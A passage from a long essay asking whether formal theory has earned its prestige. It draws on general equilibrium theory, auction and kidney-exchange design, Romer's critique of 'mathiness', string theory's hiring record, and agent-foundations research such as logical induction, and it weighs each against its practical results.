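None of this would be a misallocation if the theory had produced enough useful results. General equilibrium theory, Debreu's field, is the case critics cite most. It studies whether a single set of prices can balance supply and demand in every market at once. The theory assumes that each consumer starts with some goods, ranks all possible bundles consistently, prefers more to less, likes mixtures at least as well as extremes, and buys the best bundle they can afford with the value of their starting goods. Kenneth Arrow and Debreu proved in 1954 that such prices exist under assumptions of this kind.

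Economists also wanted to know whether there is only one such set of prices, and whether markets would move towards it. The answers depend on excess demand, which at any given prices is the amount of each good people want to buy minus the amount available. Since the theory restricts how each consumer behaves, it seemed reasonable to expect it to restrict the market's behaviour too.

Between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that assuming rational consumers hardly restricts market demand. Three properties carry over from individuals to the market. Excess demand has no jumps, it depends only on relative prices, and its total value is zero because people spend what they have. The theorem states that *any* function with these three properties is the excess demand of some economy of perfectly rational consumers, so long as no price is close to zero. The economy needs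 no more consumers than there are goods.

The core of Debreu's proof is short. Let p be the list of prices, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and let z(p) be the function to be reproduced. The product p·z(p), which is what z(p) is worth at those prices, is zero.

1. Give each good i its own enthusiast. Let eᵢ stand for one unit of good i and nothing else. At prices p, the enthusiast makes a trade in the direction eᵢ − pᵢp, which means acquiring good i and giving up a little of everything in proportion to its price. The value of the trade is pᵢ − pᵢ = 0, so the enthusiast can afford it.
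2. Multiply the trade by any positive number βᵢ(p), which may change with prices. The enthusiast's choices remain consistent. A trade chosen at prices q is affordable at different prices p only if good i is cheaper at p than at q. The enthusiast therefore only ever passes up trades made when good i was dearer, and can never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
3. Set βᵢ(p) = zᵢ(p) + μpᵢ, with μ large enough to make every βᵢ positive. This is possible because no price is close to zero. Adding up all the trades gives z(p) + μp − μp, which is exactly z(p).

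The economic reason is that a price change also makes some people richer. When the price of wheat rises, a wheat farmer has more to spend and may eat more wheat. A theorist who can choose what each person owns and likes can use these effects to cancel almost any regularity in the market as a whole. Consumer rationality alone therefore cannot guarantee that equilibrium is unique or that prices will settle down. To get those results, economists have to make further assumptions about how incomes or tastes are distributed.

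The theorem was a real discovery, and it stopped people looking for a proof that could not exist. The wider theory was useful too. Debreu credited it with preparing the way for algorithms that compute equilibria. Governments use models of that type to estimate the effects of taxes and trade policy, but those models rely on particular demand functions that the general theory does not supply. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that the theory does have testable implications if one can observe individual incomes as well as prices. But the theory did little to achieve its original aim of explaining how prices settle in real economies. Many theorists used one another's results, but few of those results predicted anything about an actual market.

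### Spectrum auctions and kidney exchange

Other mathematical economists of the same era produced some of the most useful work in the social sciences. Until the 1990s the US Federal Communications Commission gave away licences to use radio frequencies, after hearings or by lottery. In 1994 it began to sell them in an auction based on proposals by Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee. All the licences were on sale at once, bidding went on in rounds, and no sale was final until bidding had stopped on every licence. This let a company switch from one region to another as prices rose. Bidders had to stay active, so they couldn't wait to see what others would do. The commission's auctions have since raised more than $200 billion.

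Milgrom later proved that if bidders regard the licences as substitutes and bid straightforwardly, an auction of this kind ends close to a competitive equilibrium. He also showed that equilibrium prices may not exist if some licences are worth more together than separately. His work drew on general equilibrium theory but added the kind of assumption about demand that the 1970s theorem had shown to be necessary.

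An auction design that had support in theory could still fail. In 1990 New Zealand sold licences by sealed bid, with the winner paying the second-highest offer, a rule that in theory encourages honest bidding. But there were few bidders and no minimum price, and one company that had bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. The American designers knew of this failure, and experimenters tested their auction in the laboratory before the commission used it.

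Kidney exchange took longer to develop. Many patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible. In 1974 Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published a procedure, which they credited to David Gale, for trading indivisible goods without money. Each owner points to the item they like best. The pointers always form at least one circle. Everyone in a circle takes the item they pointed to, and the remaining owners repeat the process. Nobody had a use for the procedure in 1974, but thirty years later Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver adapted it so that patients could exchange donors.

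Surgeons then raised a problem that the mathematics had left out. A donor might back out once their own relative had received a kidney, so all the operations in a circle had to happen at the same time, and hospitals could not manage this for long circles. The economists reworked the theory for swaps between two pairs and helped set up an exchange in New England. American hospitals now carry out more than a thousand transplants a year through exchanges. The theory has therefore reached level 4, use in practice, after three decades at level 1.

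Defenders of patient, abstract work can fairly cite this case, but its success depended on theorists being able to make many of their assumptions true, which they could do because the designers of an auction or an exchange write its rules. General equilibrium theorists couldn't do this, because they were describing economies that nobody had designed. The successful theorists also worked with people who could tell them which assumptions were wrong.

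### Romer, Krugman and what mathematics is for

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, Romer (2015) used "mathiness" to describe theory in which words are only loosely tied to symbols, and symbols to things one can measure. He did not ask for less mathematics. His examples of good practice were Robert Solow's use of "capital" and Gary Becker's use of "human capital", in which the word corresponds to a symbol and the symbol to something measurable. His simplest example of mathiness was a model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott in which countries produce output using an input called "location". Location has no unit of measurement, and McGrattan and Prescott assumed without explanation that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asked whether an additional 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as an additional five-year-old.

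A more technical example came from a paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll, in which one version of the model has the economy's growth rate settle at a positive number only under a hard-to-justify assumption about initial knowledge. They proposed an alternative in which new knowledge arrives from outside at an arbitrarily low rate, and called the two versions observationally equivalent. Romer replied that this depends on the order of two limits. Growth eventually reaches the positive number for any fixed arrival rate, but on any fixed date it approaches zero as the arrival rate does. To use invented numbers, if the new knowledge takes 10,000 years to arrive, the economy will eventually grow at 2% a year, but an economist with 200 years of data will see almost no growth. Romer says he told Lucas and Moll about the problem before publication, but that they and the journal kept the claim.

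Romer feared that readers would stop checking the mathematics. He compared mathematical papers to used cars, whose buyers cannot tell good ones from "lemons" and so will not pay extra for quality. If too many papers waste readers' time, readers will discount all of them, and authors will have no reason to do careful work. As evidence, he cited a flawed proof in an earlier paper by Lucas. The proof required a fraction to be less than 1, but a formula on the same page implied that it was greater than 1, and neither colleagues nor referees had noticed.

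Romer's critics disagreed with him about which work was guilty of mathiness. Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* accepted the concept but applied it to Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, whose calculation Romer had used to criticize the theory in a paper by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman. Information Transfer Economics (2015), a personal blog, accused Romer of mathiness in his argument against Lucas and Moll, arguing that an economy in which innovation never arrives is too unrealistic to matter. That objection misses Romer's point about the limits, which is correct. But Romer was also attacking rivals of his own theory of growth, and if capable economists cannot agree on which papers are mathy, the word is not much use for measuring how common the problem is. Checking whether each symbol has a unit and a way to observe it would be more reliable.

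Krugman had defended formal models in "Two Cheers for Formalism" (*Economic Journal*, 1998). He thought that many people who complained about the mathematics really disliked the conclusions, and that simple models reveal contradictions that are easy to miss in fluent prose. In the 1990s he often criticised the fear that poor countries would attract enormous amounts of foreign capital and also run large trade surpluses. These cannot happen together, because a country that receives more capital than it sends out must, roughly speaking, import more than it exports. An equation with three or four terms can show this. Krugman's defence is persuasive for models of that kind, but it gives less support to long theoretical literatures that never return to a question about the world.

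### The turn to data

By the time Romer wrote, theory had been losing ground for decades. Daniel Hamermesh (2013) classified the articles that three leading journals published in one year of each decade.

| Year | Theory, including simulation | Empirical, existing data | Empirical, authors' own data | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 52% | 39% | 9% | 0% |
| 1973 | 59% | 37% | 4% | 0% |
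| 1983 | 62% | 35% | 2% | 1% |
| 1993 | 40% | 48% | 9% | 4% |
| 2003 | 40% | 39% | 18% | 4% |
| 2011 | 28% | 30% | 34% | 8% |

Joshua Angrist and colleagues (2017) used machine learning to classify a much larger set of papers published since 1980. They found that the shift to empirical work had happened within fields, including traditionally theoretical ones, rather than through the growth of empirical fields. Empirical papers had also come to receive more citations than theoretical ones.

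Criticism alone does not seem to have caused the change. Leontief made his complaint as president of the American Economic Association in 1970, and Robert Gordon made a similar one as president in 1975, yet the share of theory kept rising into the 1980s. Debreu observed in 1990 that neither man had altered the field's course. Their arguments may still have encouraged younger economists who later had alternatives to theory.

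Cheaper computing and data fit the timing better. Theory lost the most ground between 1983 and 1993, as personal computers reached every department. But computers had been improving since the 1950s, and empirical work still lost ground for the first 20 years of Hamermesh's data. One reason is that the statistics of the time rarely settled an argument. Solow explained in *Economic History and Economics* that rival theories could usually be made to fit the same historical series roughly, and that telling them apart would take long runs of data from an economy that did not change.

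Better research designs offered a way round this. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the increase and found no sign that it had reduced employment. The comparison did not require a full model of the labour market, and critics could dispute it by collecting better data. Such designs spread mainly in the 1990s, after the decline had begun, but they could explain why it continued and why economists increasingly gathered their own data. Most plausibly, cheap computing made empirical work easier and the new designs made it convincing, which gave ambitious economists another way to prove their ability.

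Economists kept using equations even as theory lost ground as a final product. In the sample that Espinosa and colleagues studied, the average number of equations per article shifted upwards again around 1990. Empirical economists use plenty of mathematics, but they use it to analyse data.

This history counts against the strongest version of Grubel and Boland's argument, because a cartel that controlled hiring and publication should have been able to prevent the change. It does not vindicate Stigler either. The correction took a generation, and a field that had always used the right amount of mathematics would not have needed correcting, unless the right amount changed as data became easier to obtain.

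### What a young field should expect

If AI alignment develops as economics did, formal work will keep its prestige as long as its practitioners select and train newcomers and nobody has a more convincing way to settle questions. It will lose share when experiments become cheap and persuasive, whether or not its critics win the argument. Silva's figures fit this prediction, since the share of agent foundations among AI safety papers fell sharply in the same years that language models became available to experiment on. Formal work would then risk neglect, especially theory that finds a use only 30 years later. Economics gives less reason to expect a correction where experiments stay scarce, as in the dispute over string theory.

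The contrast between general equilibrium and kidney exchange also suggests that formal alignment work is most likely to be useful when theorists can influence how an AI system is built, or what rules govern its dealings with other systems, because they can then try to make their assumptions true. A theory of whatever agent emerges from training is more like general equilibrium theory, which describes an economy that nobody designed.

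Two of the mechanisms work differently now that AI systems can prove theorems. Romer's market for lemons becomes more of a threat, because correct proofs are easy to produce but tying their symbols to observable things is still hard. Sutter's explanation becomes weaker, because a researcher who needs a difficult proof can increasingly get one from a machine. The department then doesn't have to hire a mathematician who will later help decide what everyone else must learn.

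## Theoretical physics: hiring and prestige where experiments are scarce

Better data helped economists move away from pure theory, but string theorists have worked for four decades without a direct test of their central idea. Critics say their field has meanwhile received jobs and prestige that should have gone to its rivals. If mathematics can hold attention without results, string theory is where we should most expect to see it.

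### What string theory proposes

Physicists have two very successful theories that do not fit together. Quantum field theory describes particles and every known force except gravity, and general relativity describes gravity. When physicists apply the usual quantum methods to gravity, they get infinite answers at very high energies and cannot remove them as they do for the other forces.

String theory replaces pointlike particles with tiny strings. A string can vibrate in different ways, and from a distance each vibration would look like a different kind of particle. One of these particles has the properties physicists expect of the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. This was a surprise, because the theory's inventors had been trying to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that a mathematical inconsistency that threatened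 such theories cancels out in some versions. Many theorists then began working on string theory because it seemed to explain both gravity and particle physics from one starting point, with almost no adjustable numbers.

The strings are probably far too small to observe. If they are near the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, resolving one would take roughly 10¹⁵ times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the world's most powerful particle accelerator.

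String theory is also hard to test indirectly because it has too many solutions. It requires six extra dimensions of space, curled up too small to notice. These dimensions can take many shapes, and fields can pass through the holes in each shape. If a shape has 500 holes and each can hold any of ten amounts of field, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations, which physicists often quote as a rough estimate of the number of solutions. Each could give a universe with its own particles and forces, so a measurement that excludes one leaves plenty of others. Many solutions look nothing like our universe. UW–Madison Physics, which hired the string theorist Jakob Moritz in 2025, describes his work as going beyond the "easy" solutions to find ones that match our universe better.

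The LHC did test a related idea, supersymmetry, which gives every known kind of particle a heavier partner. Theorists liked it partly because it could explain why the Higgs boson is so light. Interactions with other particles should push its mass up enormously unless their effects almost exactly cancel. Partner particles would make them cancel, provided the partners were not much heavier than the Higgs boson. Many theorists therefore expected to see partners at the LHC. Experimenters there found the Higgs boson in 2012 but have found no partners.

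The LHC's failure to find supersymmetric partners did not refute string theory, because the standard versions need supersymmetry at some energy, which could be far beyond the LHC's reach. But the result should have lowered the confidence of anyone who thought string theory made finding them there more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist gives string theory a 50% chance of being right, and puts the chance of the LHC finding partners at 50% if it is right and 20% if it is wrong. Finding none should lower the physicist's confidence in string theory from 50% to 38%.

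### How a theory could keep its jobs without evidence

In 2006, two books criticized string theory's dominance. Lee Smolin, who wrote *The Trouble with Physics*, had helped develop loop quantum gravity, a rival theory in which space comes in discrete pieces. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argued in *Not Even Wrong* that string theory made no predictions that an experiment could contradict. They and other critics describe a mechanism with four steps.

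1. No experiment can show which approach to quantum gravity is right, so a hiring committee cannot favour the candidates whose predictions came true.
2. The committee relies instead on recommendation letters, citations and the opinions of eminent theorists.
3. Many of the most eminent theorists belong to the largest research programme and sincerely think its problems are the most important.
4. Candidates from that programme get the jobs, train students and write the next set of letters. People who work on rival theories change topic or leave, so the rivals make little progress, which seems to confirm that they were unpromising.

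This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. One commenter on Woit's blog wrote that senior theorists are mostly open to mainstream ideas being wrong, but that departments rank physicists by how well they solve "useful" and "timely" problems, which are mainstream by definition.

Sabine Hossenfelder's *Lost in Math* (2018) puts more of the blame on taste. She argues that physicists judge theories by simplicity, elegance and "naturalness" (roughly, the absence of unexplained very large or very small numbers), and that nature need not meet these standards. Her best example is the partner particles that physicists expected but didn't find. Her account comes closer than Smolin's to the claim that mathematics itself attracts undeserved attention, because her explanation doesn't depend on any group controlling the jobs.

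Pure mathematics does not fit that claim well. Mathematicians also work without experiments, yet Woit called their field pretty healthy in a 2012 blog post, *Latest from the Rumor Mill*. In the comments, he and the mathematician Peter Shor attributed the difference to proof. Mathematicians mark exactly what they have proved, and Shor wrote that they do not treat a leader's conjecture as solid evidence. In physics, he had heard people dismiss an idea because Edward Witten, the most influential string theorist, was not working on it. If Woit and Shor are right, string theory's problem is that it often has neither experiments nor complete proofs, and more formality might have helped.

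### Whether string theorists kept getting hired

The critics are right that jobs were scarce and that a few departments trained many of the people who got them. Stephen Hsu's *Survivor* (2008) reported that over about 15 years Princeton had produced 23 of the new professors of particle theory, cosmology, string theory and gravity in North America, Harvard 18 and Berkeley 16. Many well-known departments had produced one each.

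The data came from the Theoretical Particle Physics Jobs Rumor Mill, a website that two postdocs at Boston University started in 1994 out of frustration with the job market, according to Physics Today's *Rumor mills spread word on who's hot and who's hiring*. The site's *History of the Rumor Page* says hiring seemed to depend on an "old-boys-network" and on fads, such as whether string theory was in favour. Erich Poppitz, a physicist at the University of Toronto, used the site to count first faculty jobs by subfield. *Sociology of Physics*, a discussion on Physics Forums, averages his counts over three-year periods and extends them with later Rumor Mill listings. The shares in the last column are calculated from the rounded averages.

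| Period | Particle theory hires per year | String theorists among them | String share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 2002–2004 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 2005–2007 | 23 | 6 | 26% |
| 2008–2010 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 2011–2013 | 12 | 2 | 17% |

String theorists' share of hires fell by about two-thirds in a decade, from about 27 of 54 to about 6 of 39. The numbers are small, but the drop is too large to put down to chance. The two 2006 books did not start it, because it had begun before they appeared. *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* (2024), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, follows Poppitz's data up to 2017. In 1999 departments hired more string theorists than all other particle theorists combined, but after the mid-2000s string theorists made up between a tenth and a quarter of hires. Woit, one of the theory's chief critics, reported the same fall, which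 is strong confirmation. He wrote in *Particle Theory Job Market* that someone working on the more formal end of string theory now had essentially no chance of a permanent job in a physics department.

Poppitz's counts stop in 2017, and more recent evidence is thin. The *Theoretical Particle Physics Jobs Rumor Mill* (2026) was still listing new openings and offers on 2 December 2026, but somebody would have to sort the people hired by subfield. Gizmodo's *Whatever happened to string theory?* (2025) used Google's data on printed sources to argue that string theory's standing had slipped over the past decade or so. Mentions in print measure general interest, though, rather than hiring.

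The counts also miss some jobs. Poppitz commented under Woit's post that he could not easily track jobs outside the Rumor Mill, and that he sometimes split one person between subfields. The string theorist Frederik Denef added that three postdocs from his group had just found faculty jobs, in Alberta, Austin and Milan. Such omissions could hide some string hires, but they could explain the trend only if string theorists had moved to unlisted jobs much faster than other physicists.

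A more serious objection concerns who counts as a string theorist. *Which String Theorists Are You Complaining About?* points out that most talks at Strings, the field's main annual conference, use nothing unique to string theory. People who became famous through string theory remain influential after changing topic, and their students still have an advantage, a pattern the post terms "string friendliness". When one of these people took an interest in theories of two-dimensional materials, the conference spent an afternoon on those theories. String friendliness would support a version of the critics' claim, but that version is harder to test, because almost any pattern of hiring will fit it if a programme's founders can abandon its central idea and still count as dominant.

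As with formal alignment work, a field's share of hires also means little unless we know its share of candidates. Sidelmann and Grimstrup (2025), in *Competition and survival in modern academia*, come closer to this comparison by following authors from their first papers. Of those who began in string theory or quantum gravity in 1985–1989, 74% had publishing careers longer than 12 years, compared with 58% of those who began in 2005–2010. In a sample from quantum field theory and supersymmetry, the figures for the same periods were 72% and 53%. String theory and quantum gravity therefore gave newcomers at most a small advantage, and careers became shorter in both groups. However, the first sample combines string theorists with people working on rival theories of quantum gravity, so it cannot show whether the string theorists did better than the others.

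Searches of a physics database reported in *Sociology of Physics* show that papers on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, rose from 77 in 2006 to 163 in 2012, while papers on strings and related topics fell from 1,029 to 855. String theory remained much the larger field, but the gap narrowed, when a mechanism that deprived rivals of support should have widened it.

The counts are hard to reconcile with a programme that keeps its jobs indefinitely by favouring its own. They fit Woit's other, weaker claim that departments hire in whatever few areas are fashionable. The 4 gravitons post attributes the boom of the late 1990s to exciting developments within string theory, and often attributes later fashions to experiments, such as those on neutrinos and gravitational waves. Particle physics as a whole kept producing data even though string theory did not, so departments had other candidates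 to be excited about. Woit's 2025 post on *Competition and Survival in Modern Academia* suggests that the lasting damage comes from the shortage of jobs itself, since the safest way to survive is to publish many papers within a shrinking number of accepted programmes.

### Why citations exaggerated the field's importance

Lehmann, Lautrup and Jackson (2009), in *Comment*, found that the average string theory paper received about twice as many citations as other papers in theoretical high-energy physics. They did not take this as a sign of quality or undue prestige, because string theorists wrote reference lists about twice as long and mostly cited one another. If every paper in a closed field of constant size cites 40 others in it, the average paper must eventually receive 40 citations, regardless of quality.

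*Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009), a study of citation networks, singled out a paper by Juan Maldacena as the main link between string theory and conventional particle theory, so the field was not completely closed. But its newest work became less prominent. According to *Sociology of Physics*, the 50 most-cited papers in high-energy physics in 2001 included 12 string papers from the preceding five years. The equivalent count was one in 2009 and zero from 2010 to 2012, although the list shrank to 40 papers in 2011.

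### Dawid's case for trust without tests

Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, thinks physicists can have good reason to trust string theory anyway. In *Underdetermination and Theory Succession from the Perspective of String Theory*, he questioned the common assumption that many different theories always fit the available evidence. If only a few do, a theory that has survived for decades has a fair chance of being right. He later developed three arguments of this kind.

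The *no-alternatives argument* treats the failure to find a rival theory as evidence that few rivals exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are either two possible theories or ten, with equal probability, and that each theory is as likely as the others to be correct. String theory's chance of being correct is then 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/10 = 30%. If physicists looking for a rival would fail 60% of the time with two possible theories and 20% with ten, their failure raises the probability that there are only two from 50% to 75%, and string theory's chance from 30% to 40%.

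The size of the increase depends on how hard physicists looked for rival theories. If few people were able to work on them, or the problem is simply very difficult, the search would probably fail even with ten theories to find. With 55% in place of the 20%, string theory's chance rises only to 31%. The philosopher Tushar Menon made this kind of objection in a talk to the Joint Stockholm-Uppsala Seminar in the Philosophy of Science, arguing that Dawid had not shown the support to be more than negligible. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) reports Dawid's 2020 reply that the starting probabilities his argument needs are plausible in a successful research field. The dispute over hiring also matters here, because the more Smolin is right that people working on rival theories lost out on jobs, the less those theories' failure to overtake string theory counts in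 its favour.

In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), Carlo Rovelli, another founder of loop quantum gravity, rejects the premise that string theory has no alternatives. He writes that any theory lacks alternatives if one makes suitable assumptions, but that those assumptions may be wrong.

According to the argument from *unexpected explanation*, a theory gains credibility when it explains something it was not built to explain. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the internal states of certain idealised black holes. Their answer matched a formula for black hole entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had reached by other means in the 1970s. The match is impressive, but it is between two pieces of theory, because nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. Researchers in loop quantum gravity can also obtain the formula, but only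 by adjusting a free parameter. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that unexpected explanations provide stronger support when scientists also develop many competing theories.

Finally, the *meta-inductive argument* rests on the research tradition's record. Physicists trusted the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, before they had confirmed all of it, and they found the Higgs boson almost 50 years after it was predicted. Choosing the precedents is difficult. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) objects that general relativity is a poor precedent, because Einstein checked his equations against Mercury's orbit as he worked, and other theories of gravity existed at the time. The record should also include failures. Many theorists in the same tradition expected the LHC to find partner particles, which it has not done.

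Cabrera, a philosopher at Kansas State University, suggests a more modest use for all three arguments: justifying work on a theory without yet accepting it. That seems right. They can support an estimate of what string theory is likely to achieve, but they don't add to what it has demonstrated, and they don't determine how many of a department's few posts should go to it.

### Results outside quantum gravity

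String theory has proved useful mostly in other subjects. In 1997 Maldacena proposed that certain theories of gravity are equivalent to quantum field theories without gravity in one fewer dimension. This gauge/gravity correspondence is useful because a problem that is intractable in one theory can be easy in the other. Theorists used it to calculate how easily an extremely hot, dense fluid should flow, and found a ratio of viscosity to entropy far lower than conventional approximations suggested. Physicists who collided gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory found that the resulting fluid of quarks and gluons had a similarly low ratio. The calculation applied to a simpler theory related to the real theory of quarks, so the agreement is only approximate. It still counts as a partial success at level 2, explaining a real system.

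Mathematicians gained more exact results. In 1991 Philip Candelas and colleagues used mirror symmetry, an idea from string theory, to count curves on a six-dimensional shape called the quintic threefold. They predicted 317,206,375 curves of degree three. Two mathematicians had calculated a different number by computer, then found an error in their program and confirmed the physicists' answer. Others later proved the general formula. This is level 3, use by other researchers, and those researchers were mathematicians with their own standards of proof rather than fellow string theorists.

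Hossenfelder was unmoved by such results. *Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno* (2016) quotes a passage in which she granted that string theory interests mathematicians but wrote that she was not one "to easily get floored by pretty theorems". She has a point about the original aim, since neither achievement shows that the particles around us are strings, and a funder who wanted a theory of quantum gravity has not yet received one. But judging the research only by that aim underestimates what it produced, much as ignoring the models that grew out of general equilibrium theory would underestimate that theory.

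### The comparison with agent foundations

People who argue about alignment have also drawn this comparison. Under *Agent foundations*, a commenter wrote that string theorists avoid experimental testing by studying the Planck scale and the very early universe, and that agent foundations researchers avoid it by studying idealised superintelligent systems. The commenter, who credited Hossenfelder's criticisms of string theory, thought both groups used observable phenomena mainly as targets to fit their models to. An agent foundations researcher replied that this misdescribed the field, whose goal was a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Another commenter on the forum cited string theory as an example of what happens without experiments, with beautiful mathematics and endless arguments about whether to keep funding it.

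Theoretical physicists and alignment researchers both try to describe something they cannot yet observe, and both must rely on colleagues to judge which problems are worth solving. Dawid's arguments also apply to alignment, with the same weaknesses. We can conclude little from the lack of a better mathematical account of agency when only a few dozen people have looked for one.

Alignment theory differs from string theory most in its access to evidence. Alignment theorists can train a small model, change one thing about it and train it again, whereas string theorists cannot build a device that reaches even a tenth of the Planck energy to test their theory. Tests on small models are informative only if the theory applies to existing models, which some researchers in agent foundations deny, and the results may not hold for the much more capable systems that concern them most. But developers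 are trying to build those systems, while nobody is building a Planck-scale collider, so the decisive test may come much sooner in alignment. It would also be more dangerous, because developers who rely on a mistaken alignment theory may discover the mistake through the harm it causes, whereas physicists would have lost time if string theory proved wrong.

The critics' mechanism also has a different effect in alignment, because it favours whichever programme already has the most senior people. In particle theory around 2000, that was string theory. By Silva's count, agent foundations now accounts for only a tiny share of AI safety papers. If reviewers and employers in alignment favour work like their own, experimenters have the advantage.

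## Mathematical theories of ideal agents: what they have produced

Agent foundations may now get only a small share of the attention in AI safety, but even that could be more than its results justify. The field studies what it would mean for an agent to reason and decide well when it has limited computing power, is part of the world it reasons about, and may be mistaken about its own goals.

Researchers at MIRI, which has since closed its agent foundations team, thought that safety depended on the answer. Developers cannot rely on trial and error if the first serious failure of a very capable system might be irreversible. They need reasons to trust the system before they run it, even if it will later revise its beliefs or design its successor. A theory of ideal reasoning would give them something to compare the real system with.

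The standard theory of rational choice suits this purpose poorly. It describes an agent that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. The theory assumes that the agent sees every logical consequence of what it knows, that it has the right utility function, and that one of its hypotheses is true. Real machines meet none of these conditions. Logical induction drops the first assumption, the off-switch game drops the second, and infra-Bayesianism drops the third.

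### Logical induction

Calculation alone is enough to find the 87,653rd digit of π, but someone who hasn't calculated it can reasonably be unsure whether it is a 7. Probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect reasoner must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

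*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a computer can meet. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Each day a slow process of deduction produces more theorems, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders trade at those prices. A trader is a rule that turns the history of prices into a list of trades. A trader is efficiently computable if a computer can work out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

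A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. On any day, a trader's holdings have a value under each way of marking claims true or false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and every share is now worth 50 cents more than it cost. The trader can keep buying at that price, so the gains have no limit and the market fails the test. Traders can also profit without knowing whether a claim is true. If a claim costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, buying both costs 90 cents and pays $1 either way.

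The digits of π show how the criterion leads to sensible uncertainty. Suppose the claim for day n is that digit 10ⁿ is a 7. (The example uses digit 10ⁿ because an efficient trader has time to calculate digit n.) Nobody knows a quick way to predict such distant digits, and about a tenth of the known digits are 7s. If the market priced these claims at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share at a time, collecting 15 cents each time and paying out $1 about once in ten sales, for an average profit of 5 cents per share. If the price were 5 cents, another trader could profit by buying. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents.

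Correcting the price may take a very long time. Suppose deduction settles one more digit of π each day. A share sold on day 3 concerns digit 1,000, so it settles on day 1,000. If the trader then sells another, that share concerns digit 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and settles on day 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Cleverer traders could correct the price sooner, but the criterion guarantees only that the correction will happen eventually.

Garrabrant and colleagues also constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion.

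1. List all the efficiently computable traders, and admit one more each day.
2. Give the traders budgets, and scale down any trade that could exceed them.
3. Combine all the trades into those of one giant trader, giving later traders and larger budgets less weight so that the total risk is finite.
4. On day n, search for prices at which the giant trader can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

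If any trader could make unlimited gains, the giant trader could too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's deals. But the giant trader's total gains stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1, so no trader can make unlimited gains.

The prices in step 4 exist only because traders must respond to prices gradually. For example, traders might bet on the claim "this claim's price today is below 50 cents." The claim is true and worth buying at 40 cents, but false and worth selling at 60 cents. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market with no stable price. A trader that gradually buys less as the price rises will reach a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

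This criterion alone implies, among other things, that prices settle down and in the limit obey the laws of probability. If a quick program can print one theorem a day, the reasoner eventually learns to price each theorem near $1 on the day it appears, even if proving it takes vastly longer. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of this kind, and their algorithm has 12. No algorithm can have all 17, because some of them conflict.

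Efficiency is one of the missing properties. The algorithm has no definite running time, because the time depends on the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices. No computable formula gives the time it takes for a theorem's price to get close to $1. If one existed, a computer could decide whether any claim was provable by waiting that long and checking the price. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no computer can decide this for every claim. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and hoped they would lead to practical methods. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted four years later that the theory still gave no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of the computation it needs.

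*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends logical induction from beliefs to decisions. Its agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about which choices bring high rewards, and follows those whose predicted rewards prove accurate. Levine points out a possible use of logical induction in cooperation between programs. FairBot can only find a proof that its opponent will cooperate or fail to find one, whereas a logical inductor could assign a probability to cooperation while the search continues.

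Of this work, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) comes closest to real AI systems. Dragonevskiy let simple traders bet against the probabilities that language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters gave to related claims. The models' answers were nearly consistent within one question format, but traders could lock in profits of up to 15 cents per dollar staked by comparing formats, or a claim with its negation. Training a model against such traders cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold, although half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded calibration. The improvement also carried over to a more complex logical pattern, contrary to his theory's prediction. At 7 billion parameters, some of the apparent consistency arose because models were almost completely confident about most items, and the training did not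 correct factual errors.

Dragonevskiy says he took the intuition of bounded traders from logical induction. But his experiments use neither its algorithm nor its theorems, and measuring inconsistency by guaranteed betting losses is a much older idea. Logical induction has an established theorem (level 1), and other researchers, mostly theorists, have used it (level 3). But nobody has used it to predict how a real system reasons (level 2).

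### The off-switch game

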